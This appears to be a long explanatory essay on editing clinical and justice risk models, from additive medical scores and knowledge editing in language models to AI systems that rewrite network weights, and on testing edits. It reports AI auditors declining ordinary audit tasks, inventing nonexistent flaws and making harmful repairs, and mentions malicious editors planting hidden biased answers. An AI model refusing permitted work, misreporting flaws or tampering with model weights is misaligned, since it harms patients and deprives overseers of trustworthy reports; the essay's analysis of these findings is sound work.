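| Keep the jump at very high blood pressure | None | No |
| Remove the drop after age 100 | Higher | Probably, as the data there are thin |
| Delete the asthma effect | Higher | Yes, if the score decides who is admitted |

The low blood pressure edit is partly a correction and partly a value judgment. Real readings that low do suggest sepsis, so raising the curve corrects an error for children whose readings are accurate. It also raises the predicted risk for children whose readings are wrong, which reflects the physician's view that treating a healthy child is better than missing a sick one. The asthma pattern is also hard to classify, because it is true of the records and wrong only for the decision the hospital wants to make.

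The view about false alarms makes sense for sepsis, which can kill a child within hours. It could do harm in screening for prostate cancer, where a false alarm can lead to a biopsy. Many of the tumours that biopsies find grow too slowly ever to cause trouble, and treating them can leave a man incontinent or impotent. If a screening model's curve for a blood test jumped upwards at extreme readings that were mostly laboratory errors, an editor who kept the jump "to be safe", as the physician did for blood pressure, would send healthy men for biopsies.

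Changing the decision threshold expresses such a preference more openly. If a missed case does M units of harm and a false alarm does F, treating a patient with risk p is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. A threshold of 15 percent therefore implies that a missed case is as bad as about 5.7 false alarms. Adding 0.3 to a curve out of caution has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 11.6 percent for the patients in those bins, which implies a ratio of 7.6.

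A committee can debate a single threshold, which treats everyone alike. A preference is much harder to notice when it is spread over a dozen curves. The hospital might also apply the same preference twice, if the editor raises the scores out of caution and the committee, unaware of this, lowers the threshold for the same reason. I think editors should therefore use the curves to correct errors and leave general caution to the threshold. The blood pressure edits are a partial exception because they concern a small group with suspect readings, but measuring the child's blood pressure again would be better than either edit.

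### What an edit leaves in the model

Deleting an input's effect does not delete everything the model has learned about it. Many additive models also contain *interaction terms*, each of which adds a contribution that depends on two inputs together. The sepsis and pneumonia models have ten each. In the version of the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described, one term combines age with cancer and another combines age with breathing rate. Raising the age curve after 100 does not change what these terms add for the same patients. GAM Changer displays interaction terms as coloured grids, but the edits Wang and colleagues describe all concern single inputs.

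Interaction terms can have large effects that are easy to miss. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes a model that predicts where the ground will slide sideways when wet soil loses its strength. It used data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. One site was close to a river and had shaken hard, both of which make sliding more likely, but the interaction term for those two inputs lowered the site's score by 3.7. That is far more than any edit to the medical models changed a score.

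They replaced three single-input curves with shapes that are consistent with the physics, such as a curve that only rises as shaking gets stronger. They then built matching grids for the three interaction terms among those inputs. Where an original grid differed from the new one by more than 40 percent of its range, they used the new value. At the river site, the contribution changed from −3.7 to +3.2.

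Editing lowered the model's accuracy on the test sites from 0.80 to 0.75 and its AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. False alarms rose from 6.9 to 12.2 percent of sites, while missed cases barely fell, from 13.2 to 12.8 percent. The river site, where the ground had not moved, was one of the new false alarms.

Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model made correct predictions for the wrong reason, probably because it had no information about soil type and used other inputs to compensate. That is plausible, and a model edited to fit the physics may well do better in another earthquake. But they measured the loss in Christchurch and only predict the gain elsewhere. A hospital that edits its model to fit textbook medicine faces the same problem if the odd pattern it edits out reflects something real about its own patients.

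Correlated inputs cause a similar difficulty. A patient with asthma may also have chronic lung disease or an obstructed airway, and pneumonia models have learned to lower the predicted risk for both. If an editor deletes the asthma effect, those terms still lower this patient's score. The editor has to look for every input with the same pattern and decide what to do about each one. This is hard because chronic lung disease also affects people who never had asthma.

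Caruana advises keeping the asthma column in the data during training. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because the asthma term then captures much, but not all, of the pattern. If the hospital later retrains the model on new data, the asthma term will also return unless someone repeats the edit.

The tool's safeguards cannot rule out biased or malicious edits, partly because the person who confirms the edits before saving is usually the one who made them. The physicians in both medical sessions belonged to the team that built the tool and had its developers on the call to help. A physician working alone on a busy ward might make worse edits or not edit the model at all.

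### Language models that propose edits

Checking dozens of curves for odd patterns is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) turned each curve of a pneumonia model into a list of numbers and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, what was surprising. GPT-4 pointed out that predicted risk fell at extremely high heart rates and at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble. It also suggested possible causes, such as sparse data or more aggressive treatment.

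GPT-4's answers needed checking. When asked about the average risk of an 82-year-old, it converted the age contribution of 0.29 directly to a probability and answered 57.2 percent. Lengerich and colleagues accepted this as correct, but the calculation leaves out the baseline. Adding the pneumonia baseline of about −2.2 before converting gives 12.9 percent. The older GPT-3.5 did worse, listing five surprises in a model it had not been shown.

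Current language models are far more capable. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They trained eight models on data from real patients, two of them additive models with interaction terms, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some flaws reversed the effect of a known risk factor, as the asthma pattern does. GPT-6 Astra could not see the weights, but it could invent any patient and request a prediction. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and almost always listed it first.

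It also reported an average of 22.5 other problems per attempt for the additive models. Across all the models, 60 percent of the reports that could be checked failed a test Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something small that was in the model, typically a step of 0.15 in the log-odds. Fifteen percent of the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find. When they gave it models without a planted flaw, it still listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts. A physician who receives such a list cannot assume that the top item is serious.

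GPT-6 Astra missed only one planted flaw in all three attempts, the smallest reversal, which was of an effect that averaged 0.29. The asthma effect in the pneumonia model was even smaller. This is a single case, and it occurred in a logistic regression, where GPT-6 Astra reported few problems of any kind. But it suggests that a language model could overlook a pattern like the asthma effect, which started this line of research. A program that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, although it was given a list of known risk factors and the exact kinds of flaw to look for.

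Liu and Yang also checked which unexpected relationships in the unflawed models held up in patients who joined the trial later. Only 11 percent of the 601 that GPT-6 Astra listed did, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Most of the surprising details in a flexible model may therefore be noise. This supports smoothing out small bumps more than it supports deleting everything unexpected, because some of those relationships were real.

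Given these results, language models can usefully propose edits if a program first checks that each pattern they report exists in the model. Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to find problems, not to redraw the curves. To choose a curve's new height, someone still has to decide what the score is for and which mistakes are worse, and a physician who accepts a language model's number has made that decision too.

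## Editing a neural network or a language model

In an additive model, an editor can see how each number affects a patient's score. The weights of a neural network act together, so nobody can tell from a single weight whose scores would change if it were edited. Researchers have still built methods for editing such models. Until recently these methods were fixed algorithms, but in November 2026 several groups reported on AI systems that choose the new weights themselves.

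### Why no single weight holds a rule

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of *units*. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The units in the next layer do the same with the results.

Suppose one unit in an invented pneumonia network computes

h = max(0, asthma + age/10 − 7)

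where asthma is 1 or 0, and the network adds −0.5 × h to the log-odds of death. At age 50, asthma makes no difference, because h is zero either way. At age 80, the unit contributes −1.0 for a patient with asthma and −0.5 for one without. An editor who sets the −0.5 to zero removes the asthma effect, but also raises the score of everyone over 70 who does not have asthma.

Real networks have many such units, and later layers mix their outputs. The editor could zero every weight from the asthma input, so the network would treat all patients as if they did not have asthma. But this would also remove anything true that the network had learned about asthma in combination with other findings, and the network could still apply the pattern through related inputs. This edit is not possible in a language model, which has no separate input for asthma.

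A single weight has no fixed meaning. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) took two small networks that predict death after a brain haemorrhage, reordered their units, and reversed the signs of the weights into and out of half of them. This changed every weight without changing any prediction. The reversed signs cancel out because the units apply the tanh function, for which −tanh(−z) = tanh(z). An editor who wants to know what a change does has to run the network on many different cases.

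### Three families of knowledge editing

Most research on editing large networks concerns facts in language models. Suppose a clinic's model names drug A as the first treatment for a condition, and a new guideline recommends drug B. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for correcting such an answer into three families.

*External memory* methods store the new fact outside the model's original weights and use it when a question seems related. Some add the fact to the text the model receives, which changes no weights and is much like giving the model written instructions.

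Other methods train a *helper network*, which takes a correction and predicts how the main model's weights should change. Training the helper takes time, but MEND, one such method, can then edit ten facts into a model with 7 billion weights in under 7 seconds. MEMIT, from the third family, takes almost 170 seconds.

*Locate-and-edit* methods identify the weights that seem to store a fact and change them directly. They come closest to what a physician does when she reshapes a curve.

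Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures. *Efficacy* is how often the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. *Generalisation* is how often it gives the new answer when someone words the question differently, for example by asking what to prescribe first. *Specificity* is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Youssef and colleagues cite 99.8 percent efficacy and 88.1 percent generalisation for ROME, a locate-and-edit method, on an older language model.

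### A rank-one edit, step by step

Kevin Meng and colleagues published Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in 2022. Better methods now exist, but ROME is still the clearest example of how a locate-and-edit method works. It treats one weight matrix W in the middle of the model as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the *key*, represents the subject of the question. Multiplying k by W gives another list, the *value*, which encodes what the model associates with that subject.

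1. **Find the layer.** The editor runs the model on "The first treatment for condition X is" and stores its internal signals. She runs it again with random noise added to the condition's name, so that the model loses the answer, and then restores the stored signals one at a time. Where restoring a signal brings the answer back, the model is probably retrieving the fact. This tends to happen in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name.
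2. **Compute the key.** She places the condition's name after several short texts and averages the numbers that reach W at the end of the name. This average is k.
3. **Find the wanted value.** An optimisation procedure searches for a value v that makes the model answer "drug B". A penalty discourages values that change what the model takes condition X to be.
4. **Change the matrix.** The editor replaces W with

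W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to change the outputs for common keys as little as possible. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, because the factors involving k cancel and leave Wk + (v − Wk).

A small example shows where side effects come from. Keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged. The key for condition X is (2, 1), so the old value is also (2, 1), and the wanted value is (2, 6). The difference is (0, 5), and kᵀk is 5, so the edit adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The new matrix gives (2, 6) for the key (2, 1). The key (1, −2) is perpendicular to (2, 1), so its value stays the same. But the value for a related condition with the key (1, 1) changes from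 (1, 1) to (1, 4). This unintended change is 60 percent as large as the intended one.

Within this one matrix, an editor can therefore calculate the side effect on any key, but she cannot calculate by hand how dozens of later layers will process the shifted value, or list all the keys that patients' questions will produce.

### How edits perform outside the original tests

The near-perfect scores for knowledge editing came mostly from easy tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 general-knowledge questions and picked out those that a language model got wrong. They edited the right answer into the model, starting from the original weights each time, and asked the question again. Averaged over six methods, the edited model answered 38.5 percent correctly, compared with about 96 percent in earlier tests. A simple fine-tuning method, which trains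 the model a little further on the new answer, reached 61.1 percent, slightly more than ROME's 58.5 percent.

The older tests supplied the correct earlier words as the model wrote its answer, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct answer. In one case, the edited model gave the intended answer, "April 1st", but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". A clinic's model that named drug B and then gave the dose for drug A would have passed such a test.

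Many edits in a row cause much worse damage. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time with ROME, at most 0.1 percent of the new answers were still correct, and the models had also lost nearly all the unrelated answers they checked. Fine-tuning did best, with 40.5 percent of the new answers correct. GRACE, an external memory method, preserved every unrelated answer but learned only about 2 percent of the new ones. Few hospitals would make 1,000 edits, but even in a smaller test of 100 edits in five batches, later batches disrupted the first. A team that adds edits over the years would have to keep testing the old ones.

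These were fairly small models from 2023 and 2024. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested larger ones on realistic updates, such as a company's new chief executive. Qwen3-32B recalled 90.3 percent of the facts that ROME had inserted, but only 37.7 percent when the researchers reworded the questions. It correctly answered 3.0 percent of questions that required combining the new fact with one it had already learned, such as the slogan of the new executive's company.

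Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When Gao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B do so, it recalled only 5.3 percent of the edits made with ROME.

| Method | New facts recalled | Multi-step questions answered | Related existing facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 5.3% | 0.9% | 88.6% |
| AlphaEdit, a newer locate-and-edit method | 17.5% | 3.6% | 92.1% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 96.5% | 83.5% | 90.1% |
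| Gao and colleagues' method | 98.2% | 94.4% | 95.4% |

All figures in the table are for Qwen3-32B reasoning step by step. Before any edit, it correctly answered 97.0 percent of the questions about existing facts. Gao and colleagues' method writes a short background story about each new fact, generates questions that need the fact as an intermediate step, and trains the model to answer them without seeing the story. The two methods that did well both train the model further instead of rewriting selected weights.

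Even training can fail when a new fact contradicts much of what the model has learned. In a test with deliberately false facts, the model mentioned one of them in its reasoning, labelled it "fictional" and gave the old answer. A revised guideline is far more plausible than those facts, but training on it might fail in the same way if thousands of older texts recommend drug A.

There is less evidence on medical edits. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* reports that a fine-tuning method inserted facts from a set of 930 medical edits and preserved the models' general abilities. The paper could not measure generalisation because the set has no reworded questions, so a doctor who words a question differently might still get the old answer. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which proposes stricter tests for medical edits, found that the edits can damage unrelated knowledge. *MedREK* (2025) points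 out that a revised guideline often changes several related facts, while most medical editing methods handle one at a time.

A clinic that wants its model to follow a new guideline would probably do better to supply the guideline with each question, and test how well the model follows it, than to change the model's weights. Yang and colleagues did not test this approach, but they acknowledge that it may lead to more accurate answers.

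### AI systems that edit weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of other networks and write new ones without any training. In one experiment, it repaired a network that controls a simulated car, which had failed all 256 attempts at a jump. After GPT-6 Astra changed 3.5 percent of the network's weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 attempts. In another experiment, it changed 0.016 percent of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

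Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers the second result real but limited. The small model kept getting stuck in loops. The edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of space from 93 to 33 percent, which removed an obstacle but added no mathematical ability. GPT-6 Astra could barely improve another model that rarely looped. When it could test the small model only 25 times instead of 50, the score reached only 14.1 percent. Takehi and colleagues ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how much a repeat would differ.

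Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the post presents two different techniques as one. GPT-6 Astra worked from raw weights alone only on networks with at most 172,000 weights. For every language model it wrote and ran code, and for the mathematics repair it could also run the model on practice problems, which is roughly what a human engineer would do. The difference matters when judging an AI system's explanation of its edit. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a test score may come from trial and error rather than understanding.

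Researchers have replicated the finding that language models can read a neural network's weights, but this ability seems shallow. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game a network plays in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. On three new games, GPT-6 Astra worked out where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, shows that a simple heatmap of the first layer would let a person recognise most of the original games too.

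Editing language models is harder. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested AI systems on 42 tasks in reading, repairing and writing weights. None of the systems came close to ordinary training methods at repairing a language model. In five of the tasks, the systems had to tell impossible edits from difficult ones, and the three Claude models did about as well as random guessing. A hospital that asks for an impossible repair may therefore get a useless edit instead of a refusal. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports better results. Edits by AI systems matched fine-tuning on six tasks, although they too did worse when the wording changed.

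### Two tests on clinical networks

Two of the November studies come closer to a hospital's situation. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. Four rules determine the right decision. For some networks, they hid one rule by arranging the training data so that every request that broke it also broke another rule. Those networks could ignore the hidden rule and still pass any test on similar data.

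Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the four rules and the weights, and could not run any code. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of 3 of the 433 weights. Fourteen of the repairs introduced no errors in the roughly 420,000 test decisions, and the other two introduced 2 and 18. Retraining on correctly labelled requests repaired all 18 networks in about three seconds each, but changed nearly every weight.

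In some repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 had written weights as large as 20 million. These work in ordinary arithmetic but overflow in the 16-bit format that computers often use for speed. In most of these cases, the overflow made the score undefined, and the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist.

The AI system also did poorly on healthy networks. It cleared only two of the five without being pressed for an answer. When the researchers pressed it, it reported a nonexistent flaw in one healthy network, and its attempted repair, which changed two weights, made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Comparing the networks' decisions with the four rules identified every flawed network in under a second.

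Liu and Yang used less tidy networks, with 105 to 38,401 weights, trained on simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. In one network's training data, they lowered the recorded deaths of women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network then underestimated this subgroup's risk by 1.6 on the log-odds scale.

GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when a one-sentence instruction told it to answer the request. It replied, for example, that nobody can call a group's risk too low without saying what to compare it with. When a longer instruction told it to choose a sensible comparison and continue, it declined none of 24. It still made mistakes without tools, but with a calculator it found the biased subgroup in all six runs. In three of those runs it could see only the network's predictions, so access to the weights made no difference to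 the audit.

Repairing the network went less well, even when Liu and Yang named the subgroup.

| Repair | Rise in the subgroup's log-odds (target 1.6) | Average change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra without tools, given a tolerance | 1.24 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a calculator and a tolerance | 1.48 to 1.49 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| A short script | 1.51 | 0.13 |

The subgroup makes up about 4 percent of patients, so the last column covers the other 96 percent. A rise of 0.2 takes a patient's risk from 14 percent to almost 17, crossing a treatment threshold of 15 percent. The script took 0.2 seconds and matched the best repair by GPT-6 Astra, though its makers already knew what to fix.

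### What an expert approves when nobody can read the edit

Nusrat and Nusrat see the small size of the repairs as their main advantage, since a physicist can read and check three changed weights. This is only partly convincing, because she cannot tell from the weights which requests will go to automated planning, or that one of the weights will overflow on the hospital's computers. A small edit can also have a large effect. In another network, Claude Opus 5.5 changed a single weight and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong, all on requests that should have gone to a physicist.

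The written explanation that comes with an edit is not a much better basis for approval. It may describe a flaw that does not exist, as happened with the healthy network, and Nusrat and Nusrat had no one judge whether the explanations were right. A fluent explanation of a wrong edit could be more dangerous than none, because a busy committee might accept it and approve the edit.

A domain expert can meaningfully approve a statement of what the edit should achieve, together with evidence that it does so. For the haemorrhage network, the statement would say whose scores should rise, by how much, and how far anyone else's may move. It is easy to forget that last limit. When Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to raise the subgroup's log-odds by exactly 1.6 without setting one, it added 0.8 to every patient's score. The network's output cannot jump at age 65, so patients just below and just above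 that age must get similar scores, and adding 0.8 to everyone keeps the largest error as small as possible. It also raises the predicted risk from 10 to 20 percent for some patients whose scores needed no correction.

GPT-6 Astra had given more weight to the largest error than to the number of patients affected, which is a clinical judgement. The earlier refusals were inconvenient, but they showed that someone had to choose a comparison. Experts should make these choices in writing before the AI system starts work. The independent checker should then test the result on cases the AI system has not seen, using the same software and arithmetic as the hospital.

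Deliberate misuse makes this independence more important. Youssef and colleagues warn that knowledge editing takes little computing power or data and can leave most answers unchanged, so a malicious editor could plant false or biased answers that routine use would not reveal. Knowledge editing performs poorly in realistic tests, but an attacker may need only one edit to work. AI auditors cannot yet be relied on to explain such tampering. Goworek and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could often pick out a tampered language model but never worked out what the tampering made it do. Finding unrecorded edits depends largely on good records of the original weights.

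An approver could compare every test decision by the radiotherapy networks with a written protocol, but a few lines of code could apply that protocol without a network. Hospitals use neural networks mainly where nobody can write the rules down, and in those cases an expert can check only a sample of the decisions an edit changes. If retraining fixes the same fault, the edit's small size is a weak reason to prefer it, because the expert has to rely on testing either way.

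## Testing an edit before it affects anyone

Testers usually run a model on past cases and count how often its predictions match the recorded outcomes, called *labels*. This test is misleading for many edits because the labels contain the flaw that the edit removes.

### When the labels are part of the problem

Suppose 200 past pneumonia patients with asthma all received prompt intensive care and 10 died, but 24 would have died if staff had sent them home. The original model gives each patient a 5 percent risk, so it predicts 10 deaths, which matches the records. An editor then deletes an asthma effect of −0.5. This raises each patient's predicted risk to 8 percent and the predicted deaths to 16, six more than the records show. But the hospital wants to know who would die without admission. Compared with the 24 deaths at home, the edited model is off by 8 and the original by 14.

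The edit has made the model safer but worsened its test result. More records from the same hospital would not help, because those patients received the same care.

The right test depends on why the model learned the pattern. The pneumonia model's predicted risk fell after age 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that this group may have been small and included a few unusual patients, or that people who live that long may have "good genes" that help them recover. A third possibility is that hospital staff gave them special care. Records from other hospitals could show whether the drop was a fluke. But good genes and special care would both produce a low death rate, and the edit protects patients only if special care is the reason. If the reason is good genes, the original curve is right and the edit sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

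A *causal study* tries to establish what would have happened under different care. Denying asthma patients beds at random would be unethical, so researchers have to look for differences in care that arose by accident. For example, they could compare patients who arrived when intensive care was full with those who arrived when it had space. If delay harmed patients with asthma much more than others, the edit would have good support, and the editor would have a better basis for choosing the new number. However, the comparison could mislead if intensive care fills up mainly in flu season, when patients are sicker and staff busier. Wang and colleagues call for causal work on the age effect and further experiments on asthma, but report none.

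Physicians who had no part in the edit can also read the records of patients whose treatment would change and judge who needed a bed. They should see only what staff knew when the patient arrived, because a reviewer who knows that someone survived may conclude that she would have been fine at home. They should not see either model's score. Two physicians should read each record so the committee learns how often they disagree. This method's main weakness is that reviewers may share the editor's mistake. If asthma really did make pneumonia milder, most physicians would probably still ask for a bed for patients with asthma.

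Sometimes testers can choose a better label, such as "died or needed a ventilator" instead of "died". A patient with asthma who survived because of a ventilator then counts as a high-risk case. This is easy to do because hospitals already have the records, but it works only for treatments that staff give when a patient clearly needs them. Counting every stay in intensive care would make asthma look too dangerous, because staff sent patients with asthma there as a precaution.

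Finally, the hospital can run the edited model silently beside the old one. Both score every new patient, but staff see only the old score. This shows whether the software works and how many decisions the edit would change among today's patients, but not whether the new decisions would be better, because care still follows the old score. It also takes a long time to test edits that affect few patients. The edit to the oldest patients' scores affected 28 of 5,000 patients, so a hospital with 1,000 pneumonia patients a year would see about six such patients a year, and probably none in a month of silent running. If the old score looks dangerous, staff should ignore it for the affected patients while the trial runs.

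### Two patients in 5,000

The 0.0004 fall in accuracy after that edit amounts to two patients in 5,000. Both were among the 28 whose scores changed, so the edit misclassified 7 percent of the people it affected. Even if it had misclassified all 28, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.0056, a change that would be easy to miss.

The figure of 7 percent is itself very uncertain. The simplest formula for a 95 percent interval gives 7 percent plus or minus 10, which includes impossible negative rates. Wilson's formula works better for small samples:

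(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 2/28, n is 28 and z is 1.96. The result is 0.123 ± 0.103, so the edit might misclassify anywhere from about 2 to 23 percent of patients of this age. Narrowing the margin to three percentage points either way would take about 280 such patients, and finding that many would take the records of some 50,000 people with pneumonia.

The 5,000 cases also came from the data used to train the model. This favours the original curve, which the training procedure fitted to these patients. The 30 percent of records that the researchers kept out of training would make a fairer test, but would include only about 24 people in this age range.

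Accuracy also gives all errors the same weight. Both of these errors were false alarms, so in practice the edit might have taken up two hospital beds. An edit that led a hospital to send home two patients who then died would have lowered accuracy by the same 0.0004. Testers should report false alarms and missed cases separately. The label problem would remain, though, because these two patients may have survived only because they were in hospital.

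### Finding out whom an edit affects

GAM Changer can measure performance on three sets of patients. The *global* scope covers all patients in the loaded data, the *selected* scope covers those in the edited part of the curve, and the *slice* scope covers those who share a category, such as women.

Accuracy on a slice can hide harm too. If both misclassified patients were women, and women made up half of the 5,000, accuracy for women would have fallen by 0.0008, which still looks trivial. Testers should also check combinations, such as women over 100, which none of the three scopes covers by itself.

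The tool also looks for characteristics that the affected patients share. For each input, it compares how these patients are spread over the bins with how all the training patients are spread, and calculates a distance:

d = √((p1 − q1)² + (p2 − q2)² + ...)

Each p is the share of affected patients in a bin, and each q is the share of all patients in that bin. If women were 75 percent of the affected patients and 50 percent of all patients, the distance would be √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.35. The tool lists the inputs with the largest distances first. For the age edit, gender came second among the categorical inputs, because women live longer. An editor thinking only about age could easily have missed the gender difference.

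The edit raises women's scores, so more of them would get beds and more would get false alarms. A large distance therefore does not mean that the edit harms women. Small samples also produce distances by chance. In a random group of 28 people from a population that is half women, the share of women differs from half by 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time.

### The prison tool that went into use with the wrong points

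For about a year, staff in American federal prisons used the wrong weights in the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN). The tool adds up points for up to 15 factors, such as age, criminal history and completed courses, to predict whether someone will reoffend within three years of release. It has separate scales for men and women, and for any crime and violent crime. Prisoners can generally use credits from courses and work to leave prison early only if their risk is rated minimum or low, rather than medium or high.

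Officials changed the tool before prisons began using it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), they removed two factors that might carry racial bias, age at first arrest or conviction and voluntary surrender. They also added a factor for time without disciplinary offences, which gave prisoners another way to lower their scores. They accepted a loss of about one percent in predictive accuracy. Other points also changed, so this was closer to retraining than to an edit.

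PATTERN has a label problem too, because it counts a new arrest as reoffending, and arrests depend partly on where police look for crime. Critics also objected to counting people who had only broken the conditions of their release, because they expected this to disadvantage Black prisoners. The department found that such violations were the only reoffending for 7.3 percent of Black and 7.9 percent of white people released. These similar rates are a good answer to this objection, but they don't measure bias in arrests.

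Prisons began using the revised tool in January 2020. That August the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired two outside consultants, who checked the published tool against the developers' data and code. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists four errors they found.

| Part of the tool | Scale | In use | Correct |
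|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last serious offence in prison | Men, violent crime | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Time since last serious offence in prison | Women, any crime | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Criminal history | Women, violent crime | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Cut-off for minimum risk | Men, any crime | Below 11 | Below 9 |

The first two errors look as if someone had swapped two neighbouring columns. The third gave women with the longest criminal records 20 points instead of 10. Medium risk on that scale starts at 20, so if a woman's other points added up to zero, this error alone could keep her from early release. The fourth error mattered less, because it only moved men between minimum and low risk.

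Earlier tests had missed the errors in the published tables because the developers had tested the model on their computers, which used the correct points. Their accuracy figures therefore did not apply to the tables prison staff were using.

The Bureau of Prisons, which runs the federal prisons, had to reassess 1,745 people whose risk category was wrong because of these errors. The figure of about 14,000 in WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) comes from a different comparison. The consultants had also found mistakes in the training data. For example, the developers had counted each day of work in the prison factories as a separate completed programme. When the consultants corrected the data and retrained the model, 37 of 60 weights changed and 14,170 of 130,669 prisoners moved to another category.

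Most of those moves did not affect early release. Only 5,478 people crossed the line between low and medium risk; 2,893 moved below it and 2,585 above it. The National Institute of Justice first announced a reassessment of all 14,170, then limited it to the 1,745 because the Attorney General had not approved the retrained version.

Little of this was visible in the accuracy figures. The original and retrained versions all had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79, although more than a tenth of prisoners changed category.

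Staff made even more errors when filling in the form. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that for more than 20 percent of prisoners, the risk level staff had recorded by hand differed from the one a computer calculated. The bureau automated the scoring in 2021. Few courses ran during the pandemic, which limited the credits people could have lost. But the bureau also used the scores to help decide who could serve their sentence at home, so some people may have missed that chance.

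The bureau corrected the four errors in 2021 and planned to rescore everyone with a retrained version in May 2022. At the same time, the department raised the cut-offs for reoffending of any kind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) estimates that this would raise the share of Black male prisoners rated minimum or low risk from 31.7 to 43.1 percent, and the share of white male prisoners from 55.7 to 65.2 percent.

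The report highlights the ratio between the two groups, which by these percentages falls from 1.76 to 1.51, although the report gives the new ratio as 1.42. The gap in percentage points shrinks only from 24.0 to 22.1. Testers should choose their measure before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever makes the change look better. New cut-offs also leave the scores unchanged. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) found that the tool still overpredicted general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

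### When other models use the score

Even a correct edit can cause trouble if another model uses the edited model's score as an input. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, illustrates this with an invented hospital that uses four AI systems from different suppliers.

- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious if A rates the patient as high-risk.
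- System C watches for deterioration on the ward. It raises the alarm sooner for patients whom A rated as high-risk.
- System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's output.

The supplier of System A recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A's scores now mean something slightly different, but B and C still use them as before. C may therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it, and D depends on C.

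An edit to one system could also cause problems in another. Suppose a physician removes an asthma effect from System A, which moves many patients with asthma into the high-risk group. System C now raises the alarm sooner for these patients, who often breathe fast anyway. Nurses get more false alarms and may start to ignore them. Testing System A alone would not reveal this problem.

The remedy is to run past cases through all four systems, once with the old version of A and once with the new, and compare the recommendations from B, C and D. The hospital has to organise this because each supplier knows only its own product. It also needs a list of everything that uses the score, including informal rules such as "call the consultant if it is above 20".

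### A test protocol

The editor and the independent checker should agree on the limits in this protocol before anyone sees the edited scores.

| Test | Result that should stop the edit |
|---|---|
| State which decision the score serves, whose scores should change and by how much | Nobody can say, or the labels reflect past care and there is no other evidence |
| Score a few cases by hand and compare them with the software staff will use | Any difference |
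| Rescore past cases from outside the training data and list every changed decision | More changes outside the intended group than the agreed limit |
| Count missed cases and false alarms for each subgroup, with 95 percent intervals | The upper end of an interval is above the agreed limit |
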